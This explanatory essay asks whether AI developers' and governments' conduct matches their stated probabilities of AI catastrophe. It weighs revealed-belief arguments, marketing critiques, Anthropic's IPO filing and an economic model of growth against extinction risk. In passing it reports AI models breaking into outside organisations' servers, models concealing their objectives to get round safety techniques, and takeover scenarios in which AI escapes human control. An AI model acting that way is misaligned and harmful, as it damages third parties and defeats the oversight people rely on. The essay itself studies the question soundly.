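# Do AI developers and governments act as if they believe the stated risk of AI catastrophe?

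## Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe and the conduct they are compared with

Several people who lead, advise or work for the top artificial intelligence companies put the chance of an AI catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, at 10 percent or more. These companies keep building more capable systems, and governments have placed few binding limits on them. The question of whether anyone can sincerely believe this and act this way reached a mass audience in September 2026.

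On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. His announcement, which the Hindustan Times printed at length in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, agreed within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people. The estimate was his own and not the company's, as the Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all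 humans’*, and he called the risk from present models low. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Within a week a former Google DeepMind employee repeated the warning, as CNA reported in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

Coxon had anticipated the objection "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" and gave a different answer for each of his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic did understand it, he wrote, but they thought that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

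Much of the public accepted neither explanation. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes readers who put the warnings down to publicity or a wish to lift share prices, and others who thought the belief impossible because a real believer would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, later applied the same reasoning to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose position he called "undermined by his actions". Goedecke's sceptics and Wilkins discount the stated belief because it doesn't fit the conduct, whereas Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, takes the researchers at their word and condemns what they do. Both readings depend on the stated numbers having a definite meaning, which is less certain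 than the headlines suggest.

### What kind of number p(doom) is

Such a figure is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It expresses a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It can't be calculated from past cases the way an airline's crash rate can, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence. Shendruk (2026) objects on these grounds in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, arguing that the 10 percent figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist who has himself offered an estimate, grants much of this. He told CNN, in remarks Axios quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess from gut feeling.

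Shendruk is right that the figure is not based on measurement, but the speaker is still making a claim. Someone who says 10 percent believes that catastrophe is nine times less likely than its absence, and should reject any plan that makes sense only if the chance is one in a million. Across many unrelated claims held with the same confidence, about one in ten should come true. Forecasters can check this for rainfall or elections but not for extinction, which can happen at most once and would leave nobody to record the result. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, 10 percent may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. These numbers are probably safer to read as orders of magnitude, since a speaker who says 10 percent might have said 5 or 20 on another day, but is unlikely to have said 0.01.

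### Who has said what

Company leaders had acknowledged the risk, without giving a number, well before 2026. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. They included the heads of three frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and his fellow academic Yoshua Bengio also signed. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, remarked on Meta's absence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*,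 the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed it sincerely.

Amodei has gone further and given figures, though for loosely described events. At a conference in July 2023, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). By 2025 the range on record was 10 to 25 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented that range as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, whereas a later Axios article presented it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". In September 2025 an interviewer asked him on stage for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really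 badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

The two figures add up to 100, so the 25 percent, taken literally, covers every future that is not a very good one. Amodei may not have meant his answer on stage to be exhaustive, but even then the 25 percent could include disasters that most people survive. In 2023 he had spoken of people doing "very bad things" with models that are good at biology and engineering, and had put existential risk only at the extreme end of his concerns about systems that escape control. If, purely for illustration, one in five of his bad futures ended in extinction, his probability of extinction would be 5 percent. That is half of Hubinger's minimum, although Amodei's headline number is two and a half times that minimum. Only Amodei knows the true share, so his figure and Hubinger's are not interchangeable.

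Other leaders are even vaguer. The estimate given by Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has varied between 10 and 20 percent (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave no number on a podcast that year, but he called the underlying risk "pretty high" and said he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios. He is optimistic because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows, so "pretty high" describes the risk before people respond to it.

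Altman has declined to name a figure. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he thought AI probably would not kill everyone but did not rule it out. When Shontell raised the 10 percent in September, he answered that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He added that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies must act so as to take none of those risks, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”*. Altman thus offers a standard of conduct instead of a probability. In one respect this commits him to more than Amodei's number does, because observers can hold OpenAI to the standard without knowing what Altman believes.

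Hassabis told an audience at Stanford in May 2026 that humanity has "little margin for error" over the next decade and that the public is right to be concerned, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). He had spoken in the same vein the previous December, as Axios reported in *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), and gave no percentage at Stanford. His colleague Lila Ibrahim calls the risk of extinction "not zero" and any specific figure "just guessing", as Basir (2026) reported in *Can AI cause human extinction?*

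Christiano is the most explicit about conditions. He formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its nonprofit board in September 2026, when he put a catastrophic loss of human control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* gives these figures and adds that he called them subjective judgements, not the output of a model. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means by a takeover that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and that no person could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, which is not the same as everyone dying.

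The table sets these statements side by side. Hubinger's wording is from CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

| Speaker | Date | Probability | Event | Time span and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | 10–20% | "this will go wrong" | none given | Oreskovic |
| Dario Amodei | by 2025 | 10–25% | extinction in one press account, "a catastrophic outcome" in another | none given | Axios; Axios |
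| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | by 2025 | up to 20% | AI destroys the world | none given | Axios |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | no number; risk "pretty high" | p(doom) scenarios | before humanity responds | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, academic | by August 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years | Basir |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years; from future superintelligence | CBS News |
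| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | September 2026 | 4%; 15% | catastrophic loss of human control | one year; three years | Webtekno |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | about 10% | AI takeover | the next year | Constantin |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | a coin flip | AI takeover | three years, if laboratories build as fast as they can | Webtekno |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July and September 2026 | declines to give one | human extinction | none given | TMZ; Prothom Alo |
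| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | no number; "little margin for error" | the transition to advanced AI | the next decade | The Stanford Daily |

The time spans of these forecasts matter as much as the events they describe. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10 percent would come to about 1 percent a year, Hinton's range to between 0.4 and 0.7 percent, and Christiano's three-year figure to about 5 percent. None of the three claims that the risk is constant, and Hubinger attributes it to systems that do not exist yet, so the conversion gives only a sense of scale. Even so, Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" implies a lower annual risk than Hubinger's "over 10 percent", though it looks higher when the time spans are left out. Retelling can also change the dates. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, but Shendruk reported Hubinger's claim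 as destruction "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four.

These speakers are not outliers in their field. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median answer was 10 percent, with a quarter of respondents at 1 percent or below and a quarter at 25 percent or above. The survey asked about extinction or extreme disempowerment, which again is broader than the death of everyone. This broader usage is common. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also groups extinction and permanent disempowerment, under the heading "extinction doctrine". At the extremes, Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, says 99.99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks doom is far less likely than nuclear war.

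### The conduct, and two tools for judging it

Critics compare these probabilities with what companies and governments do. Frontier developers keep training stronger systems and raising money to do so. In September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, while OpenAI postponed its own until 2027, with Altman citing safety. Developers spend much less on making their systems safe than on making them capable, and governments spend little on the problem. Regulation is light. In September, a bill that would let Congress switch off dangerous models was still moving through the House of Representatives, and Senator Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence was only a proposal. The record is mixed, however. Developers paused some of their work in 2026, and in July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to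 help develop ways to deliberately slow frontier AI development.

Axios illustrated the mismatch by asking whether you would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and whether you would build it and let others board. The comparison has force, especially the second question, because the builder imposes the danger on other people. But a flight offers passengers little beyond arrival, while the people who build AI expect much greater benefits from it. Deciding whether to accept a risk requires knowing how bad the disaster would be and how good the alternative is, as well as the probability of disaster.

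The standard way to combine the probabilities and values of possible outcomes is expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results. A bet with a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a 90 percent chance of winning 200 dollars has an expected value of −100 + 180, a gain of 80 dollars. If the possible loss is 2,000 dollars instead, the expected value is −200 + 180, a loss of 20 dollars. Judged by expected value, the first bet is worth taking and the second is not, even though the probability of losing is 10 percent in both.

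When the losses are deaths, economists and regulators often use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose that 100,000 people each pay 100 dollars to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they pay 10 million dollars and prevent one expected death (100,000 × 1/100,000), so they value one statistical life at 10 million dollars. No one in the group has said how much money they would accept to die. The method depends heavily on the risk being small. A 10 percent chance of death is ten thousand times larger than this one, and most people who would pay 100 dollars to remove the small risk do not have the million dollars that removing the large one would cost at the same rate.

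## How a belief is inferred from an action, and where the inference can fail

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to reduce a known risk. Critics of AI developers use similar reasoning to infer a probability instead of a value. They assume that developers, like almost everyone, would count the death of humanity as an enormous loss, and they infer from the developers' actions how likely the developers think it is. A probability inferred from someone's conduct in this way is called a revealed belief. If it is far below the probability the developer has stated, the critics conclude that the developer doesn't mean the stated number.

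### The argument in premises

In full, this revealed-belief argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The speaker's stated probability is sincere or it is not.
2. The conduct is a considered choice, and the agent who makes it is the one who gave the probability.
3. An agent with the speaker's values would not act this way at the stated probability.
4. So the speaker's real probability is lower than the stated one, or the speaker contradicts himself.

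The first premise is trivially true and only separates two cases. If the statement is sincere, the contradiction is that the speaker does what nobody with that belief and those values would do. If it is insincere, the speaker's true estimate differs from the stated one, and the third premise implies that it is lower. Without that premise, it could just as well be higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, lean towards thinking it is higher in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To them, "20 percent" sounds like the figure people give when they can't deny a risk and don't want to worry anyone.

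How well the second premise fits depends on the speaker. Hubinger gave his own estimate, but he does not decide alone whether Anthropic trains its next model. Amodei comes closer to being one agent who both speaks and acts. A single special share gives Anthropic's founders, voting together, 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But a company with seven founders and about 5,300 employees does not have a single estimate of the probability of catastrophe the way a person does.

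Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. To apply it, an observer has to know how the speaker values the possible outcomes and what he thinks would happen if he stopped. A developer who expects rivals to build the same systems anyway will think that stopping would change the risk very little, so he can state a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and keep building without contradiction.

### What a choice can measure

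The philosopher Frank Ramsey explained how to measure belief through action in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He held that a belief is largely a readiness to act, and that its strength can be measured by the odds at which the believer would bet. Someone who would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains believes to degree 0.2 that it will rain. Ramsey thought this test was sound in principle but crude, because an extra dollar matters more to some people than to others and because some people like or dislike betting itself.

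Another of his examples has no money in it. A traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road, and sees a man across the fields who could tell him for certain. How far will he walk to ask? Call the value of reaching the right place r, the value of ending up in the wrong one w, and the trouble of the detour c. Asking gives him r − c for sure. Guessing gives him r with probability p and w with probability 1 − p. At the longest detour he would accept, the two are equal, r − c = pr + (1 − p)w, and therefore

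p = 1 − c / (r − w).

Suppose a traveller would accept at most 20 units of trouble to walk over and ask for directions. If reaching the right place is worth 100 units more to him than reaching the wrong one, he is 80 percent sure of his road. But an observer sees only the walk, not what the right place is worth to him. An observer who assumes the difference is 40 units would infer from the same walk that he is only 50 percent sure.

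Ramsey dealt with this by asking for many choices instead of one. He would first find a proposition that the person thinks is as likely to be true as false, and doesn't care about either way. He would then use gambles on it to build a scale of the person's values, and use that scale to measure their other beliefs. Nobody has such a record of choices for Amodei or Altman.

The same difficulty arises when the choice is whether to build AI. Suppose success would be better than a world without the technology by B, catastrophe would be worse by L, and the probability of catastrophe is p. Building has a positive expected value when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means p is below B/(B + L). A developer who builds on this reasoning has shown that he puts p below 20 percent if he judges the loss to be four times the gain, and below 1 percent if he judges it to be 99 times the gain. An action therefore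 shows an upper limit on the probability only if the stakes are known, and a critic who infers a low probability from the action has assumed what the stakes are. The critic may be right that extinction is far more than four times as bad as any benefit is good, but he may then be disagreeing with the developer's values, and the stated probability could still be sincere.

### Why a person who expects doom might still save for retirement

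People often use pensions to test whether someone sincerely believes in the risk of AI catastrophe. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) raises the question of why anyone would pay into a pension if there is a more than 10 percent chance that everyone dies first.

Suppose a researcher has $100,000 to divide between spending now and spending in retirement. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, with all of that risk falling before she retires. For simplicity, assume that savings earn no interest, that she cares equally about both periods, and that the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to what she already has to spend in that period. With no risk of doom, she would split the money evenly. With a 20 percent risk, retirement spending counts for only 80 percent as much, because she may not be alive to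 spend it. The best split is then 1 to 0.8, or about $55,600 now and $44,400 later.

A one-in-five chance of extinction reduces her savings by about $5,600. Even at 50 percent, she would still put away a third of the money, because she would need it if she survived. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing about her p(doom) from the fact that she has a pension. Even an observer who knew the exact sum couldn't tell whether she was worried about extinction or just impatient. Her other expectations about AI also affect how much she saves. She has less reason to save if she thinks AI will make everyone rich, and more if she thinks it will take her job.

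Share prices can be equally uninformative about whether investors expect a catastrophe. Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Strong demand for the shares need not mean that investors think the company is unlikely to kill everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if it did. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that outcome, whatever probability he gives it.

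Saving for a pension is only partly comparable to developing AI, because building frontier systems may make catastrophe more likely and saving for a pension does not. The pension example counters the claim that anyone with a high p(doom) would stop planning for the future, but it does not justify adding to the risk.

### Four different charges

Critics who decide that someone's conduct does not fit their stated probability of AI catastrophe may accuse them of any of four things: insincerity, self-deception or weak will, recklessness, or logical inconsistency. Critics often fail to distinguish these charges, though evidence for one can count against another.

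An insincere speaker gives a risk estimate for some gain, without believing it. Lower estimates in private messages would be evidence of insincerity, as would estimates that change with the audience or warnings that stop once they hurt the speaker's interests. Conduct that doesn't fit the estimate is weak evidence on its own, because it doesn't show that the speaker knows his own opinion and misreports it.

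Other people mean what they say but don't act accordingly. In "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs" (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white academic who sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent and can defend the view well, yet feels surprised whenever a Black student makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a whole pattern of dispositions to speak, feel, expect and act in certain ways. Juliet has only part of the pattern, so he says she is in between believing and not believing. The revealed-belief argument assumes that a person has a single true probability in mind, but someone in Juliet's condition may not have one.

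Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some AI executives are deceiving themselves about the risk. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they write that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually anticipate can differ. Their example is Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". They say it shows what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a missing mood, since someone who fully believed the first half would show grief or horror. They also note that researchers who now justify their work by the need to beat China did not give that reason when OpenAI began. Reasons that change while the conduct stays the same are fair evidence of self-deception, though a change in circumstances could produce the same pattern. A weak-willed researcher, by contrast, fully believes her stated estimate of the risk and thinks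 she ought to resign, but stays for the salary or the company of her colleagues. The best evidence of weak will would be her own admission.

A critic can accuse a speaker of recklessness without doubting that the speaker believes the warning. The charge is that the speaker believes in the danger and imposes it on others without a good enough reason, which is close to the criminal law's idea of consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Evidence that a warning is sincere therefore strengthens this charge, even though it weakens the charge of insincerity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with bridges, where engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's lowest figure for the risk from AI, 10 percent, is ten thousand times higher. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that many technology executives, like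 bankers before 2008, are "gambling with other people's lives more than their own", and may overrate the protection that their fortunes and bunkers would give them. To establish recklessness, a critic would also have to show that the speaker refused an available safer course.

The third premise fails for a few people in the field because their values are so unusual. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Someone with that attitude could sincerely expect extinction and still build AI without contradiction.

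Logical inconsistency is the hardest of the charges to prove. Ramsey argued that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could be led to accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and still builds AI breaks none of those laws. To prove inconsistency, a critic needs two commitments that contradict each other, such as a refusal to run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe for some benefit and a willingness to run a 10 percent risk for the same benefit. Altman comes closer to this than Amodei does, because he has said that companies must take none of the risk, and OpenAI continues to develop its systems. His position is consistent only if he thinks OpenAI's precautions remove the risk, or if he meant "none" loosely.

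Someone who says the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent but privately believes it is 1 percent cannot be consciously disregarding a 20 percent risk, though they may well be reckless about the 1 percent risk. A critic therefore has to choose between accusing them of not believing the risk they state and accusing them of consciously disregarding it.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

The warnings could work as marketing even if nobody invented the danger. They suggest that the product is powerful and that the company giving them is a responsible one to buy from. The State of AI, a news site, says Anthropic could discuss existential risk for five years without giving up much, and that doing so set it apart from its competitors. Amodei has himself linked safety with sales, telling Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic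 reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that forecasts win attention and reputation whether or not they come true. Some critics also see a political benefit in the warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) complains that they distract from harms the industry already causes, such as job losses and the environmental damage from data centres.

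A great deal of money was also at stake. Hubinger gave his estimate about seven weeks before Anthropic's prospectus became public, and the share sale that followed raised $81 billion. The financial motive may date back to the companies' founding. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015 executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by describing AI as a world-ending issue to funders who believed it more sincerely than the executives did.

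A company about to sell shares also has reasons to keep quiet about extinction. Such a warning suggests that its products are powerful, which investors like, but also that lawsuits and regulation may follow, which they dislike. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is also hard to explain as marketing. The high share price shows that the warnings did not deter enough investors to spoil the sale, but it cannot show whether they helped.

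The fear of AI catastrophe is much older than the AI companies. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within a decade, as ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was formally founded. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades and he had worked in the field for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed (transcript on openparliament.ca). This history shows that the companies did not invent the fear. But a company can exploit an old fear, and Krueger acknowledged that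 chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

If warning of extinction were good for business, more companies would presumably do it. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Lovely (2024) reviewed public statements by the leaders of the largest technology companies and found that Musk was the only one then in charge who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he worried about how lawmakers would see companies like Facebook.

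Lovely also found that Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI came closer to profit. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he did not think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 blog post on AI's future did not mention extinction. If the warnings were marketing, they would more likely have grown louder as sales grew. But the comparison between companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because a young company short of capital and talent may gain from dramatic claims that would only cause trouble for Microsoft. Amodei and Altman also both warned the public again in September 2026, while their companies were preparing to sell shares. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, so the timing is equally consistent with real alarm and salesmanship.

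Private statements are more direct evidence of belief, but they are scarce. Lovely asked an employee of one leading developer whether the founders took the risk seriously. The employee claimed to have discussed it with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings" and found it was usually "quite a genuine concern". But insiders have loyalties that can bias their accounts, and readers can't check this anonymous claim.

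A resignation is stronger evidence of belief when the person stands to lose something by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He told the New York Times that he had been prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them back. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is weaker evidence, because he gave his age as a reason along with the wish to warn people. Such resignations provide little direct evidence of what those who stay believe. Coxon's case provides some, because he vouched for his former colleagues' beliefs while condemning their conduct, and he had no obvious reason to flatter them. However, he had worked at Anthropic for only a few months, according to the Los Angeles Times.

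### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the risks to investors' money and can be sued for false statements. Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

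The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence that the company believes the warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers have a reason to include even a remote danger, because investors can sue over one that the company left out. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the passages quoted in the press give no probability, so they are compatible with a very low one.

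Some of the wording is also conditional. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a passage saying that advanced AI could pose such risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", followed by a warning that Anthropic's own efforts may fail. Mowshowitz read the document closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. This is a problem for the marketing theory, since one would expect a company that promoted itself with warnings of catastrophe to emphasise them most when selling its shares. It is also a problem for Anthropic, because investors read a milder account than the public had heard from Hubinger.

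The phrase "within our organization" is probably the filing's best evidence of sincerity, because it states as fact what people at the company think, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. Together with the private testimony and the early warnings, it makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders and researchers privately regard the danger as negligible. It does not settle whether Amodei's actual estimate is 25 percent or 5 percent, or whether he only half-believes it, in the sense Schwitzgebel describes. OpenAI's share sale has been postponed, so the same check cannot yet be made on its leaders.

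### From the belief to the risk

Even if an observer established that Amodei's real figure is 1 percent, this would be reassuring only if his beliefs reflect the actual risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody's estimate deserves that kind of trust. In September 2026 they republished a 2024 essay with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they considered the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

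Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. One way is to count past cases, but there are none for extinction by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of one. Another way is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory of how the event would happen. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, with the help of past observations, because the system is purely physical. There is no such theory for AI, which leaves personal judgement. A reader has no more reason to accept an unsupported judgement about AI than an unsupported claim that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor do not accuse the forecasters of trying to mislead,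 and they do not object to forecasting in general.

Published estimates of the risk vary widely. In *Prophecy*, Véliz cites a group of nine forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent, and a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The events and dates differ, but hardly enough to explain an eightyfold gap. Véliz thinks the lower figures are probably nearer the truth and says that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless".

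However, people inside the companies see systems that nobody else has seen. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them was a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing internally. Similarly, one of the three Anthropic systems that hacked into outside organisations was an internal research model. Employees could study such models before the public knew what they had done, which gives them an advantage in judging what the next generation of systems will be able to do and how often those systems will ignore instructions.

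Insiders' knowledge covers only part of the question, however. A forecast of extinction also depends on biology, weapons and how governments respond, and insiders may know less about these than outsiders do. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, has made this objection, as Talking Points Memo reports in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction. They concluded that an actor would have to overcome significant constraints on any of them, but did not rule extinction out. Insiders may also be able to observe less and less. Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well it has aligned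 them "may decline as a result".

If an insider's actions revealed a low estimate of the risk, that would therefore be modest evidence about the next generation of models and very weak evidence about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a stated 10 percent applies equally to a revealed 1 percent. But their case is about public policy, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A developer who believes the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent still has to decide how to act on that belief, even if nobody else has good reason to share it.

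## Whether the expected benefits can justify building AI at the stated odds

How much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for AI's benefits depends on how people value wealth and whether AI also lengthens their lives, according to Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth. Using the methods economists use to weigh money against risks of death, he found that the acceptable risk ranges from almost nothing to more than 50 percent. Many critics assume that no benefit could justify a 10 to 25 percent risk, and so think no reasonable person would build AI at those odds.

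### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) describes a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption, or what they spend on goods and services, by 10 percent. This is a generous assumption, since American living standards have grown by about 2 percent a year over the past 150 years. Each year of use also brings a small chance that the AI kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, the paper assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so either everyone dies or everyone enjoys the higher consumption from then on.

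After T years of use at growth rate g and yearly risk δ, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society picks the T that makes e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible. Here u(c) is utility, a measure of how good life is at consumption c, and being dead counts as zero. Jones uses a standard form of it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

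The number γ measures risk aversion, or how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and Jones chooses it to match the value of a statistical life. That value is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, so a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

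Society should keep the AI running as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives it can expect to lose. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, so society should eventually stop. It should do so when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the annual probability of catastrophe.

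In the logarithmic case, γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so the value starts at 6. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, and society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches 10. By then consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Survivors' utility rises from 6 to 10, so expected utility is 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, which is above the starting 6. Society would break even at a total risk of 40 percent.

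If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. The threshold is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's estimate is below that threshold, while Christiano's three-year figure is about three times the threshold. Someone with logarithmic preferences could therefore build AI at Hubinger's estimate and refuse at Christiano's, provided that AI delivered 10 percent growth.

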